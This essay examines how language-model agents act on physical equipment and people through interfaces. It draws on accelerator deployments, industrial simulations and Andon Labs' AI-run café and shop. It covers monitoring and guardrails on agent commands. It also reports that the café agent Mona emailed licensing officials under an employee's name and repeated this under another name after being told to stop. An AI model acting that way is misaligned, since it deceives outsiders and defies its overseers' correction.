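A competent user could still catch the mistake with basic physics. The software now shows every temperature as a third higher than it is, so a vessel left overnight in a 21 °C room shows 28 °C, and water boiling in it at normal pressure shows about 133 °C. Current language models can give the boiling point of water, so an agent could notice the problem if it learned from a technician or a camera that the water was boiling. It could also ask a technician to put the sensor in a bath of known temperature and compare that temperature with the one on the screen. This tests the whole path from sensor to software, including the conversion.

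The consequences depend on the direction of the error. If the replacement's range had been 0–300 °C, the same 8.8 mA would have meant 90 °C, and the agent would have overheated the vessel without any sign of it in the reports.

### A lamp at Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours, and part of the reactor core melted. After the same valve stuck open a year earlier, the plant had installed an indicator lamp in the control room. The lamp showed only that the control system had sent a signal to close the valve, not whether the valve had closed, which added to the operators' confusion during the accident.

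The summary of the accident by IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, lists the lack of a valve position indicator among the root causes and notes that a "command to close" signal is not an adequate substitute. The lamp was reliably tied to something physical, an electrical signal, but nobody had tied it to the valve's position, which the operators needed to know.

An agent can easily mistake a command for its physical result. A tool call that returns "success" often means that a program accepted the command, and a setpoint of 60 shows only that somebody asked for 60. The operators at Three Mile Island had bodies, training and a control room on site, and were still misled because no sensor measured the valve's position. An agent would need that sensor too.

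### The wrong unit on the way to Mars

The NASA spacecraft Mars Climate Orbiter was lost as it arrived at Mars in September 1999. During the flight, it regularly fired small thrusters to slow the flywheels that controlled its orientation, and each firing pushed it slightly off course. Software on the ground calculated the size of each push and wrote it to a file for the navigators.

NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) found that the specification for this file required newton-seconds, but the software wrote pound-force seconds. One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so a push of 10 pound-force seconds is 44.5 newton-seconds, but the navigation software treated it as 10 newton-seconds. It underestimated every push by the same factor, and there were 10 to 14 times as many of these firings as the navigators had expected. The navigators planned for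 the spacecraft to pass 226 km above Mars at its closest. Later calculations put the figure at 57 km, well below the 80 km minimum that engineers thought it could survive.

In this case the designers had correctly specified what the numbers meant physically, and the navigators reasonably assumed that the software followed the specification. The programmers had not followed it, and the board found no sign that anyone had tested the software from end to end. This is a good reason to attach units to the data itself, as Zhu and colleagues propose for laboratory instruments. But a label alone would not have been enough, because a program can label pound-force seconds as newton-seconds.

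Signs of the error appeared months before the loss. The navigators began using the files in April 1999, and within a week it was apparent that the files understated the pushes. But the navigators could directly measure the spacecraft's motion only along the line between it and Earth, and most of the thrust was at right angles to that line. The spacecraft's own software calculated the same pushes in the correct units and sent the results to Earth, but the navigators did not know this until long after launch. According to NASA, an early comparison of the spacecraft's figures with the tracking data might have exposed the mistake.

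A second source is therefore most useful to an agent if it doesn't share the first one's weak point. The spacecraft's own figures were useful in this way because they did not pass through the faulty ground software. In the transmitter example, a separate thermometer would also qualify, but another display of TIC-107 would not.

### Does it matter that designers assigned the meaning?

A critic could accept all of this and still say that the readings mean something only because people decided what they would mean. John Searle defends a general version of this view in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). He argues that a person's thirst is about drinking regardless of what anyone else thinks, while a French sentence about thirst has its meaning only because French speakers use it that way. Searle calls the sentence's meaning derived, and by this standard "TIC-107" and "60" also have derived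 meaning.

Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) gives a more detailed account of instruments. The pointer of a fuel gauge depends on the amount of fuel in the tank, the current in the gauge's wires, and the weight pulling on the bolts that hold the tank in place. It therefore indicates all three, in the sense that smoke indicates fire. But it represents only the fuel, because people gave it the job of indicating fuel.

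In Dretske's terms, a transmitter current of 8.8 mA indicates 45 °C after the replacement, because that is the temperature that produces it. But the job engineers gave 8.8 mA is still to stand for 60 °C, so the reading is false. Engineers can choose what a current stands for, but that choice doesn't change the vessel's temperature. The reading's meaning depends partly on what engineers assigned to the current and partly on what causes it, and a user who wants to control the temperature needs the two to agree.

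For that purpose, it makes little difference that the meaning is derived. A human operator uses the same number with the same derived meaning and can still control the vessel. The designers made it possible to request any temperature in the range, but the agent chose 60. Searle's distinction matters more to the separate question of whether the agent itself means anything by "60", which a well-calibrated sensor cannot settle.

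A practical drawback of derived meaning is that it can lapse. Unlike the connection between thirst and drinking, the connection between 8.8 mA and 60 °C has to be maintained by people, who can change it without telling the agent.

Some of the designers may soon be AI systems. In *Spec2Control*, Koziolek, Braun and colleagues (2025) at the engineering company ABB had language models draft the control logic for industrial plants from written requirements. In tests with 65 complex cases, their system produced 98.6% of the correct connections by itself and saved about 95% of the human labour. If an engineer didn't find a missing connection, an agent that later used the plant would inherit the error, just as it would inherit a human designer's mistake.

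### Agents at particle accelerators

In 2025 and 2026, several groups let language-model agents operate real equipment of this kind. Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility*, connected one to the control system of the Advanced Light Source, which has more than 230,000 signals. The agent could look up about 10,000 of the most important ones in a database that accelerator staff already used. A mistake could interrupt the beam, and any interruption stops dozens of experiments for at least half an hour.

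In the main demonstration, a user asked the agent to test the machine's insertion devices, which are rows of magnets with an adjustable gap between them. The agent had to find the largest and smallest gap that each device had used in the past three days, move each device from one to the other and back, and measure the height of the beam along the way. It found the right signals for "gap" and "beam size", retrieved the old data, wrote the scripts and ran the scan. An operator had to approve anything that wrote to the control system. The beam size was about the same whether the gap was opening or closing, as the researchers expected. The agent prepared the test in a few minutes, while an expert usually needs several hours to do so by hand. The scan itself still took about an hour.

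The user's request specified 30 gap positions, five measurements at each, and a 5-second pause after every new setpoint to let the magnets settle. The pause matters for the same reason as the lamp at Three Mile Island, because the software can order a gap that the magnets have not yet reached. Here a person supplied that knowledge.

*Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes the software framework the agent ran on. The framework produces a complete plan before it takes any action, and the user can edit or reject individual steps. Reading data and writing commands are separate modes, and a facility can limit which signals the agent may change and by how much.

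Several other accelerators now use Osprey. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes its use at the Advanced Photon Source near Chicago. Most of the agents' work there is read-only. In one case, an agent triggered a set of fast measurements to find the cause of an unwanted 60 Hz motion in the beam, and found one magnet power supply that was much noisier than the others. Staff have scheduled it for inspection. Where agents may write, software checks each command against a list of permitted signals and each signal's limit. So far they control equipment only in well-defined procedures, such as measuring the quality of the beam in the injector, the part of the machine that supplies the main ring. For that measurement, the agent selects the settings and starts an existing routine.

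Du and colleagues also recommend that after an agent repairs a fault in a facility's computer systems, new observations should show that the service works again, because completing the command doesn't prove it. This rule would have helped at Three Mile Island.

Some facilities leave physical protection entirely to layers below the control software. *Lightfall* (2026) describes a May 2026 session at an X-ray station in which a scientist asked for a scan in one sentence, and an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved two motors and recorded a detector's signal. The control software managed permissions and kept a record, while limits in the motor controllers and separate safety hardware were meant to prevent damage and injury.

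The agent in *Adaptive Control of Scientific Instruments with Nonstationary Responses through Multimodal Agents* (2026) probably had the most direct control. Shi, Li and colleagues tested it at a fusion company in China, where it tuned ion sources, devices that produce the particle beams used to heat a fusion experiment. Tuning normally takes operators repeated rounds of firing the source, studying the measurements and adjusting the settings, and can last weeks or months. The agent proposed values for four voltage settings and one gas-flow setting. Before a programmable logic controller applied them, a separate program checked that they were within the permitted bounds, did not change too fast and avoided known bad combinations. People supervised the work. The sources produced a beam in 86.8% of 409 shots.

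This experiment also shows a limit of premise 1. In three consecutive shots with identical settings, the current in the accelerating part of the source was 41.54, 0.00 and 33.65 amperes. The settings had a well-defined physical meaning each time, but the result also depended on the state of the electrode surfaces and the vacuum, which nobody could fully measure between shots. Designers had tied the commands to voltages and gas flow but not to a good beam, which the agent had to work towards from one shot to the next.

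The form of the readings also mattered. Shi and colleagues had four language models judge the quality of 455 past shots. All four did considerably better with physical quantities that ordinary software had extracted from the measurements than with pictures of the same signals. An agent may therefore borrow some of its interpretation from the software that processes the data.

### Agents in buildings and plants

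Buildings have simpler equipment than accelerators, but there is less evidence from real buildings. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a review of research on heating, ventilation and air conditioning, found 15 papers mainly about control. Only two reported results from an occupied building, and both came from the same project in one office. A language model controlled the climate in that office during two periods spanning about seven and a half weeks. Energy use was 47.9% below the baseline, and discomfort fell by about 26%. *ThermoLLM* (2026) reports that giving the model thermal images of the building did not noticeably improve the balance between energy use and comfort.

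These improvements are large, but they come from only one office, and the size of a saving depends on how wasteful the baseline was. The review finds a weaker case for unrestricted control than for agents that explain or propose actions, with simulation, optimisation software or a person checking them.

*OperAItor* (2026) tested agents on a detailed simulation of a chemical plant that makes about 4 tonnes of acetone an hour. The agents had to deal with faults before these forced the plant to stop. Eleven automatic safety functions worked independently of the agents. With no agent, 18 of the fault scenarios ended in a stop. An agent based on Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from 2024, reduced that to 13 with no check on its actions, and to 7 when a program with fixed rules rejected inadmissible actions. When a language model judged the actions instead, 15 scenarios ended in a stop, more than with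 no check. A stronger model might be a better judge, but the result supports the accelerator teams' choice to enforce limits with ordinary software.

Simulations are useful for testing an agent's decisions but are a poor test of premise 1. In a simulated plant, the tag, the valve and the sensor match because the same program defines them. A transmitter has the wrong range only if the researchers choose to include that fault.

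## What it takes to aim at an outcome through an interface

Real equipment can fail in ways that nobody planned, so an agent needs more than correct tags and calibrated sensors. It also has to find out when something has gone wrong. Premise 3 of the borrowed grounding argument requires feedback for this reason, but it doesn't specify how good the feedback has to be, or what counts as steering an outcome through somebody else's equipment. The idea of effective reference makes this more exact. An agent has effective reference to an outcome, such as sample 14 being at 60 °C, if three conditions hold:

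1. Something ties the symbols that the agent uses to that outcome.
2. Commands that use those symbols change the outcome as the agent intends, across a range of circumstances.
3. Reports reveal when the commands have failed.

This is a working definition of a term that isn't standard in philosophy, and one could reasonably draw its boundary elsewhere. "Intends" here means only that the agent's choice of command depends on its goal, so that it would have sent a different command if the job had called for 50 °C. This leaves open whether the agent has intentions in the fuller sense that philosophers of language disagree about.

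The result has to happen because of the command. Schwenkler's *Understanding 'Practical Knowledge'* discusses Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of leaves that make judgements about where they are going as the wind blows them about. Their judgements always match their movements, but they have no power over where they go. Similarly, an agent that ordered the sun to rise every morning would always get the result it ordered, even though the order didn't cause it.

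The range of circumstances an agent must handle depends on the job. A heater that brings a tube to 60 °C in a laboratory at 20 °C may not reach that temperature in an unheated shed in January, so an agent that works in both places needs a heater that works in both. How quickly reports must arrive also varies. Schwenkler mentions the philosopher Donald Davidson's example of a man who intentionally makes a stack of legible carbon copies without knowing that he is doing so. The man can check the bottom sheet afterwards and start again if it is blank, so a late report is good enough, but it would be useless to an agent heating a vessel that boils over in two minutes.

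### How it differs from reference, influence and understanding

An agent with read-only access to a plant can refer to a vessel's temperature and check it every second, but it lacks effective reference because it can't change the temperature.

An agent can also influence something without having effective reference to it. The computers that run the agent give off heat, so a long series of tool calls slightly warms the data centre. But none of the agent's commands is about the temperature there, and the agent receives no reports of it.

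Effective reference also differs from understanding. A trainee on her first night shift may know only that TIC-107 is a temperature, that it has to stay at 60, and that she should ring the engineer if a separate thermometer disagrees with the screen. She has effective reference to the vessel's temperature without knowing what the vessel contains or why it needs heating. The retired engineer who designed the vessel understands it far better, but he can no longer log in to change anything.

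### Why reports matter

Suppose that a command works 80% of the time, and that the agent repeats it once if a report says it failed. If *r* is the share of failures that the reports reveal, the chance that the step ends in success is:

0.8 + (0.2 × *r* × 0.8)

If the report only echoes the command, as when a program answers "done" to everything, *r* is zero. The agent never retries, and its success rate stays at 80%. If the report is right about half of the failures, the rate rises to 88%, and if it is right about 95% of them, to 95.2%. The gap widens when a job has ten steps that all have to succeed:

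| What the reports do | Success in one step | Success in all ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Echo the command | 80% | About 11% |
| Reveal half of the failures | 88% | About 28% |
| Reveal 95% of the failures | 95.2% | About 61% |

Good reports also help with the failures that remain. If reports reveal 95% of failures after both the first and second attempts, the agent will find out about roughly three quarters of the steps that still end badly, and it can then stop and call somebody. With an echo, it doesn't find out about any of them.

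These figures assume that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first, that the ten steps succeed or fail independently, and that the reports never record a success as a failure. Each of these can be wrong. If a command fails because a valve stem has stuck, repeating it won't help, and the success rate stays at 80% even with perfect reports. If one loose cable causes all the failures, the ten steps tend to succeed or fail together, so the chance of completing all ten is higher than the table shows.

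False alarms matter most when repeating a command does harm. Writing 60 to a setpoint twice is usually harmless, so an agent could send every such command twice and succeed 96% of the time without reading any reports. Adding a reagent is different if a second dose ruins the sample. Always sending that command twice would succeed only 32% of the time, because usually both doses would go in. If reports were right only half the time about both successes and failures, an agent that acted on them would succeed 56% of the time, which is worse than if it never retried.

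### A director who never sees the building

In *Intention*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) imagines a man directing the construction of a building purely by giving orders, without seeing it or receiving any reports. His imagination, which Anscombe says would have to be superhuman, must replace the perception that a director would normally use. He has to settle everything in the right order, whereas someone merely wondering how to build a house can leave points unsettled. Anscombe holds that he has knowledge of what is done, and calls it practical knowledge.

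Anscombe takes from Aquinas the idea that practical knowledge is "the cause of what it understands". The director knows that the house has four windows because he ordered four, whereas a visitor knows it from seeing them.

Schwenkler explains the contrast through another of Anscombe's examples, in which a man shops around town from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the shopper's list but he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and changing the list would not fix it. If the detective writes "butter" when the man bought margarine, the detective should correct his own list. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit.

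An agent's commands specify what should happen, like the shopper's list, and its readings should record what did happen, like the detective's. A report that only echoes the command can be mistaken for evidence that the command was carried out. The lamp at Three Mile Island gave operators roughly this kind of report, since it showed that the signal to close a relief valve had been sent, but not whether the valve had closed.

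The director has only the shopper's list. By the definition above, he lacks effective reference to the building, even if the house goes up exactly as he ordered, because nothing would reveal a failure. He would give the same orders if the builders had all gone home on the first morning. If his builders never made a mistake, reports would add nothing to his success. But if they carried out each order correctly 99.9% of the time, they would have only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 orders without an error.

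Anscombe raises this difficulty herself. Orders can go unobeyed, and if a person's practical knowledge would be the same either way, it is hard to see how it can be knowledge of what happens. Schwenkler answers that people can be mistaken about what they are intentionally doing, and that their knowledge of it can be practical even if it rests partly on perception. If so, getting reports wouldn't make the director a mere observer of his own project, because he would still decide where the windows go.

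*Practical Knowledge*, a discussion of the same part of Anscombe's book, argues that people don't strictly have to know what they are doing to do it intentionally. An agent without reports might therefore still aim at an outcome in a weak sense, by acting to bring it about. Someone who puts a message in a bottle aims at a reader in this sense. Premise 3 is about steering the outcome, which is more demanding.

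### An interface that becomes a simulator

Suppose an agent has spent a week heating samples in a real laboratory. On Monday night, an engineer redirects the agent's tool calls to a simulator for a test without telling it. On Tuesday, the agent sends the usual commands and gets the usual readings, but the heating block in the laboratory stays cold.

When the agent writes "sample 14", it plausibly still refers to the real tube, because it borrowed the label from people who were talking about that tube. But its commands no longer affect the tube, and the agent can never learn this from the simulator's readings. The agent has lost effective reference overnight, although nothing inside it has changed. Effective reference therefore depends on both the agent and the interface, so developers cannot establish it by testing the agent alone.

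An unannounced switch from a simulator to real equipment could do more damage than the reverse, because an agent that thinks it is still in the simulator may try a setting it would never knowingly risk on real equipment.

### What remote gardeners could know

People who used robots over the early web had similar doubts about what was at the other end. In August 1994, the engineer Ken Goldberg and his colleagues were testing a web page that let strangers use a robot arm to dig for objects in a sandbox. As Goldberg (2000) recounts in *The Robot in the Garden*, a man named Don Patterson e-mailed, "I don't believe that this is real," and pointed out that the site would be easy to fake, which Goldberg conceded. The book, a collection of essays he edited, is about what people can know of distant places through such machines.

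Goldberg, in *Telerobotics and Telepistemology*, describes a notorious fake, a site that claimed to have a web camera above a public toilet. It attracted many visitors before people discovered that it always sent the same photograph of an empty stall.

*The Robot in the Garden* takes its title from the Telegarden, which ran from 1995 to 1999. Visitors to its website directed a robot arm that planted and watered seeds in a small bed of soil at a museum in Linz, Austria. In the book, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argues that it was reasonable to doubt the garden was real, because seeds took weeks to sprout and a library of stored pictures could have produced everything visitors saw. Dreyfus thinks such doubts lose their force when people can handle distant things in real time and through several senses, as surgeons do in keyhole surgery. They then feel that they are dealing with the thing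 directly rather than drawing conclusions from a screen.

This may describe well how people come to feel present somewhere, but a real-time response is weak evidence that anything is there, because a fast enough simulator would also respond in real time. Goldberg suggests checks that are more useful to an agent, such as studying how shadows fall, how objects respond to gravity, and what happens when the same action is repeated. Goldberg also notes that specialists at NASA trust their remote systems because the organisation they work in vouches for them, whereas any determined teenager could set up a web camera.

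An agent could combine these ideas by picking a random number, then asking a technician to write it on the tube and send a photograph through a separate system. The photograph would be good evidence unless whoever runs the simulator also controls that system.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman compares remote robots to thermometers in his chapter of the same book. He thinks such a device can give people knowledge if it reliably leads them to true beliefs, but it also matters how easily they could have been fooled. Goldman describes a driver who sees a real barn in an area full of papier-mâché barn fronts. The driver correctly believes he is seeing a barn but doesn't know it, because he would have believed the same of the fakes. Similarly, someone who happens to find a website showing a real garden, when many such websites are forged, may not know that the garden is real.

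Goldman admits that it is hard to say which fakes count. With barns, the nearby ones seem to matter, but every website is equally near to someone at a computer. An agent's case is a little easier, because what matters is where its own tool calls could go. If its developers regularly connect it to a simulator through the same interface, the agent has to take seriously the possibility that it is using the simulator now. It has much less reason to worry if no simulator of the laboratory exists.

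Goldman considers the view that people need better evidence to count as knowing something when a mistake would be worse for them. Some Telegarden users cared enough about their plants to arrange plant-sitters when they went on holiday. On this view, they might need better evidence than a casual visitor to know that a marigold had sprouted. Whether or not the view is right about knowledge, it makes sense for an agent to check more often when a mistake would be worse.

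Jeff Malpas, another contributor, makes the more general objection that people can reach distant things only because they already deal directly with things close to them, such as a keyboard and a screen. An agent has no keyboard in front of it, so if Malpas is right, its knowledge of a distant laboratory would differ fundamentally from a person's. But his argument concerns how beliefs come to be about anything at all, and it doesn't show that the agent's commands would fail to warm a tube or that its readings would be wrong.

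### Burning a banknote without believing in it

*Legal Tender* (Goldberg, Paulos and colleagues, 1996) let web users damage banknotes with a robot. According to the Archive of Digital Art, visitors saw two 100-dollar bills, one real and one counterfeit. After registering, each visitor got a small area of one bill and chose an experiment to perform on it, such as burning. The site then displayed the US law against mutilating banknotes and asked whether to proceed. Dreyfus reports that the site afterwards asked participants whether they believed the bill and the experiment were real, and that almost all said no.

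Dreyfus concludes that the participants felt no real risk. Their answers also show that effective reference doesn't require belief. If the installation worked as described, a visitor who burned part of a bill while thinking it was all a hoax had still picked an experiment, changed the paper as intended and received a picture of the result.

Disbelief is still a problem, because people who think the reports are fake have no reason to act on them. Goldberg imagines a Telegarden visitor who has heard from an expert that such sites can be forgeries, and so believes that clicking the button doesn't water any garden. The garden is real, but its water tank is empty that day. The visitor is right that the button waters nothing, and has a good reason for thinking so, but doesn't know it, because the reason has nothing to do with the tank. A visitor who trusted the pictures could have seen that the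 soil stayed dry and told somebody. An agent that dismissed its readings as simulated would likewise miss the failures they revealed.

### Swapped labels and lucky results

Suppose somebody swaps the labels on tubes 14 and 15. The agent orders sample 14 heated to 60 °C, a robot heats the tube that now has that label, and an accurate sensor reports 60 °C. Whether the agent had effective reference depends on which outcome we mean. It controlled the temperature of the tube now labelled 14. But if its job was to heat the blood sample that a technician collected on Monday, it heated the wrong one and couldn't tell from the sensor's report.

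Now suppose the job requires both tubes to be at 60 °C. The agent sends two commands, and both samples get the right treatment despite the swap, but only by luck. If the job had called for 60 °C and 40 °C, each sample would have got the other's temperature. The agent doesn't have effective reference to either sample's temperature, because that requires its commands to work across a range of circumstances, including other settings it might reasonably choose.

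Goldman has a similar case about knowledge. A parent takes a child's temperature with the only working thermometer in a cabinet of defective ones, which would read normal even if the child had a fever. The working thermometer correctly reads normal, and it would have shown a fever if there had been one. Goldman still denies that the parent knows the child's temperature is normal, because the parent could easily have picked a defective one.

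Mistakes can also cancel each other out. Suppose the labels are the wrong way round and somebody has separately swapped the two entries in the sample database. Every command about Monday's sample then reaches Monday's sample. The definition counts this as effective reference, provided reports would reveal a failure, because it depends on whether the tie works, not on whether anyone made it correctly. But the tie lasts only as long as both mistakes do. If a technician corrects the labels, the next command will heat the wrong tube. So an agent that has to work there for a month needs a tie that survives ordinary corrections.

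### A clerk who cannot read the orders

A clerk carries a manager's orders to a workshop and brings back the replies. She cannot read the language the orders are written in, but furnaces heat up and cool down because of the papers she carries. The orders refer to the furnaces, the workshop usually follows the orders, and the replies describe any failures.

The manager has effective reference to the furnaces because he would write a different order if he wanted a different temperature. The clerk, who is part of the interface from the manager's point of view, doesn't have it. She would deliver whatever he gave her, and she couldn't tell a reply about a fire from a reply about lunch.

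A language-model agent sometimes does little more than this clerk, although it can read. If a user types "heat sample 14 to 60 °C" and the agent copies the numbers into a tool call and repeats the answer, the user is steering. The agent takes over some of the steering when its commands depend on the goal and on the reports it receives. For example, if it reads that the tube is still at 52 °C after an hour, it might ask a technician to check the heater.

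The clerk could also do a little of the steering herself. Suppose she learns that a reply on red paper means the workshop hasn't carried out an order, and she starts delivering those orders again. More orders now get done, though she still has no idea what any of them is about. She has effective reference to whether the workshop has carried out an order, but not to the temperature of a furnace. An agent could be in the same position if the only report it gets is whether a program ran without errors. Its commands may mention temperatures, but it can reliably steer only whether the program runs without errors.

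### Whether this is only control

The most serious objection to the definition is that effective reference is just control. Control engineers already ask whether commands can change the state of a system and whether measurements reveal that state. A thermostat connected to a heater and a thermometer does well on both tests. If an agent's commands change a temperature, and its readings show when they haven't, then the agent controls the temperature. Calling this "reference" might seem to add only the suggestion that the agent means something.

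Much of this is right. Two of the three conditions describe control, and meeting them wouldn't show that the agent means anything by its words. But control is always over something in particular, and a feedback loop can work perfectly on the wrong thing. With the wrong transmitter installed, the controller held the current steady while the vessel stayed too cold. When the labels were swapped, the robot had full control over the temperature of the wrong tube. To explain either failure, we have to say which temperature or which tube the command was about.

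A good specification says what a thermostat is supposed to control, but the thermostat never uses the specification. If the heater breaks, the thermostat just keeps signalling for heat. An agent can use the label "sample 14" in a command to a heater, a question to a technician, a search through old records and a warning not to open the tube. If the heater breaks, the agent can ask somebody to put sample 14 in a warm bath.

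Schwenkler illustrates Anscombe's view of this kind of flexibility with a woman called Vashti making her daughter's breakfast. Asked why she is moving her hand, she says she is cracking an egg. Asked why she is doing that, she says she is making a soufflé, and the soufflé is for breakfast. Each action is a means to the next. If the oven failed, she could presumably scramble the eggs and still feed her daughter.

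An agent's plan can have the same order, and an engineer can test for it without first deciding whether the agent has a mind. The engineer could disconnect the heater and see whether the agent finds another way to warm sample 14 or only repeats the command. Calling this ability symbol-guided control doesn't affect the argument, because premise 3 only requires that the agent can steer the outcomes its commands are about.

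## Acting through hired people

If the heater under sample 14 fails, an agent can ask a technician to put the tube in a warm bath. Like the heater, the technician is then part of the interface, because she turns the agent's message into a physical change. But she understands what the message is for, so she can add to it, correct it or ignore it. During 2026 the research company Andon Labs put AI agents in charge of a café and a shop with human staff. The results show how much an agent can get done through people, and how much of the interpreting those people do.

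### What a worker adds to an order

The Opentrons heating device needs an exact target temperature, but an instruction to a technician can leave a lot out. "Put sample 14 in the 60 °C bath for ten minutes" doesn't include checking that the cap is tight, keeping it above the water, or drying the tube afterwards. The technician does all this because she knows what warm baths are for, and some of what she knows would be hard to put into words.

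A technician may also notice that an order makes no sense. Control software can reject a temperature of 600 °C if somebody has entered a limit, but it will accept an absurd order that is within every limit. Safety hardware also blocks some commands, but only those its designers thought of. A technician who reads "keep the blood samples in the warm bath over the weekend" will probably ask whether the agent meant the fridge. She might instead put the samples in the fridge without asking, or refuse to touch them because a label warns of infection.

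A technician who corrects an agent's orders can hide the agent's mistakes from it. Suppose one order in ten is wrong, and the technician silently corrects 90% of the wrong ones. The agent gets the right result 99% of the time and has little reason to change how it writes orders. If a temporary worker who follows instructions literally takes over, the success rate falls to 90%. If the technician reports each correction, the agent has a chance to improve before that happens.

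A good result therefore doesn't show how much of it the agent steered. One way to find out is to ask what the worker would have done with a different order. The agent had no influence on the samples' temperature if she would have chilled them whatever it wrote. But if an order for 50 °C would have led her to set the bath to 50 °C, the agent steered the temperature, even though she supplied everything else.

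### Whose aim the worker achieves

Suppose an agent orders a barista to have sandwiches ready by noon. The barista decides what goes in them, how to slice the bread and where to put them on the counter. It may seem odd to call the lunch the agent's achievement when the barista did so much of the thinking.

Ludwig (2017), in *Proxy Agency*, examines how one person's act can count as the act of another person or a group. For example, a corporation files for bankruptcy when its lawyers file the papers. The filing counts as the corporation's act only because the corporation has authorised the lawyers and because the people they deal with recognise their role.

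A principal, the person or group a proxy acts for, can leave the proxy a lot of freedom. In one of Ludwig's examples, someone gives another person power of attorney to invest his money as she thinks best. When she buys shares, he counts as buying them. He intentionally handles his investments through her, but he doesn't intentionally buy those particular shares, which he may never have heard of.

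By the same distinction, the agent aimed to have sandwiches at noon, in the limited sense that it would have ordered something else if its job had required it. The barista chose cheese over ham. If asking for soup would have produced soup, the agent steered the kind of lunch, however little it contributed to the cooking.

Ludwig's account applies only partly here, because it concerns acts that depend on social recognition, such as selling a house or announcing a policy. Physical acts often work differently. Ludwig points out that you can't butter your bread by having someone else butter it, although you can cause it to be buttered. Causing a physical outcome in a controlled way is enough for premise 3 of the borrowed grounding argument.

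An AI agent may also be unable to authorise anybody. In Andon Labs' businesses, however, the company holds the leases and formally employs the staff, so it is more natural to treat the company as the principal. Ludwig allows for chains in which a proxy appoints further proxies. If a club leaves hiring to its president, the club hires whoever the president hires, even though the members never intended to hire those particular people. Andon Labs is in a similar position when its agent picks a barista, provided that an AI agent can fill the president's role. That is also disputable, because Ludwig's proxies accept their roles and exercise their own agency in them. Legal responsibility for what the staff then do is a separate matter.

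### The café without a stove

The café opened in Stockholm in mid-April 2026. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Andon Labs gave Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, a budget of about $21,000 and told it to run the café at a profit. Human baristas made and served the coffee, and Mona sent them instructions on Slack.

Much of this worked. Mona arranged electricity and internet, opened accounts with bread and pastry wholesalers, and advertised for staff. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, Mona hired two baristas after reviewing applications, and sold 300 coffee vouchers for $952 to a customer who wanted to give away coffee. The results were physical as well as administrative, since the bread arrived and people drank the coffee.

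*Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' description of Mona's best-known mistake. In the first week of stocking the café, Mona ordered 120 eggs, although there was no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff answered that the eggs would probably explode.

Mona had effective reference to the delivery of eggs, but not to cooked eggs. For the delivery, the word "eggs" meant eggs, the order brought them, and the staff could have reported a missing box. For cooked eggs, only the second condition failed. Mona's words were about cooking those eggs in that café, and the staff's replies revealed the problem, but no order of Mona's could produce a boiled egg there. The staff detected both errors, and they caught the second before anyone had acted on it, whereas a sensor in the oven could have detected the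 explosion only after it happened.

Fresh tomatoes were spoiling too quickly, so Mona also ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. Canned tomatoes keep longer, so the order solved the problem as Mona had framed it, but they were no use in a fresh sandwich. The baristas put purchases like this, including 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves, on a shelf that customers could see and called it the Hall of Shame.

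Mona's orders for napkins and gloves probably had little to do with its lack of a body. Landymore quotes Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs, who suggested to the Associated Press that Mona forgot earlier orders once they fell outside its context window, the text a model can take into account at once. PYMNTS reports that Mona placed ten orders with one supplier of disposable goods in 48 hours. A manager who walked past the boxes every morning would have noticed the surplus, but so would an agent that checked a stock list before each order.

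In other cases the staff made up for Mona's mistakes. Mona missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times and had to place expensive emergency orders. One arrived at 5 a.m., and a barista had to come in on his day off. When Mona ordered bread too late, the baristas took sandwiches off the menu. The café stayed open, but on those days the baristas were as responsible as Mona for customers getting their coffee.

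People outside the company found some of the mistakes. Mona applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit and attached a sketch it had generated without seeing the street, although a barista with a phone could have supplied a photograph. Mona's label for the sketch could still refer to the street through the café's address, but the drawing itself was more like the ant's accidental picture of Churchill, because nothing in the street had shaped it. The police sent the application back for revision, and Mona eventually got the permit. It therefore had effective reference to the permit, thanks to an official who read the application, but not to the layout of the street.

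Willison objects that the police and the suppliers never agreed to take part in the experiment. When Mona made a mistake with an order, it often sent suppliers several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY". Willison wants a person to check any outgoing action that affects others. The objection is fair for borrowed feedback in general, because somebody has to spend time providing it.

Even clear feedback didn't always change what Mona did. PYMNTS reports that it wrote to alcohol licensing officials under the name of an Andon Labs employee because it reasoned that they would answer a human faster. After the company told it to stop, it did the same under another employee's name. By Ludwig's standard, these emails were not the employees' acts, since neither had authorised them.

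Mona's commands have not made the café profitable, which is its main goal, although the accounts clearly show the failure. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that in November the café had fewer than 10 purchases on most days, and that running the model often cost as much as the day's revenue or more. Cafés run by people often lose money too, so the losses alone don't show that Mona's lack of a body is the problem.

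### The shop and the dismissal

*The AI store manager fired its first human* (Stan, 2026) describes Andon Market, Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, which opened in April 2026 and was managed by an agent called Luna. Luna ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had $100,000, a company card, internet access, email, a phone line and access to the shop's security cameras. It chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, hired the staff and commissioned a mural.

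The cameras showed Luna things that a worker's text message would not. According to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, Luna saw a worker using a phone during a quiet hour and tightened the staff handbook's rules on phones. Some of its orders still went wrong. It tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan while using a contractor website's list of countries, probably because Afghanistan comes first in most such lists. It also scheduled an internet router delivery for early on a Sunday without checking that anybody would be there.

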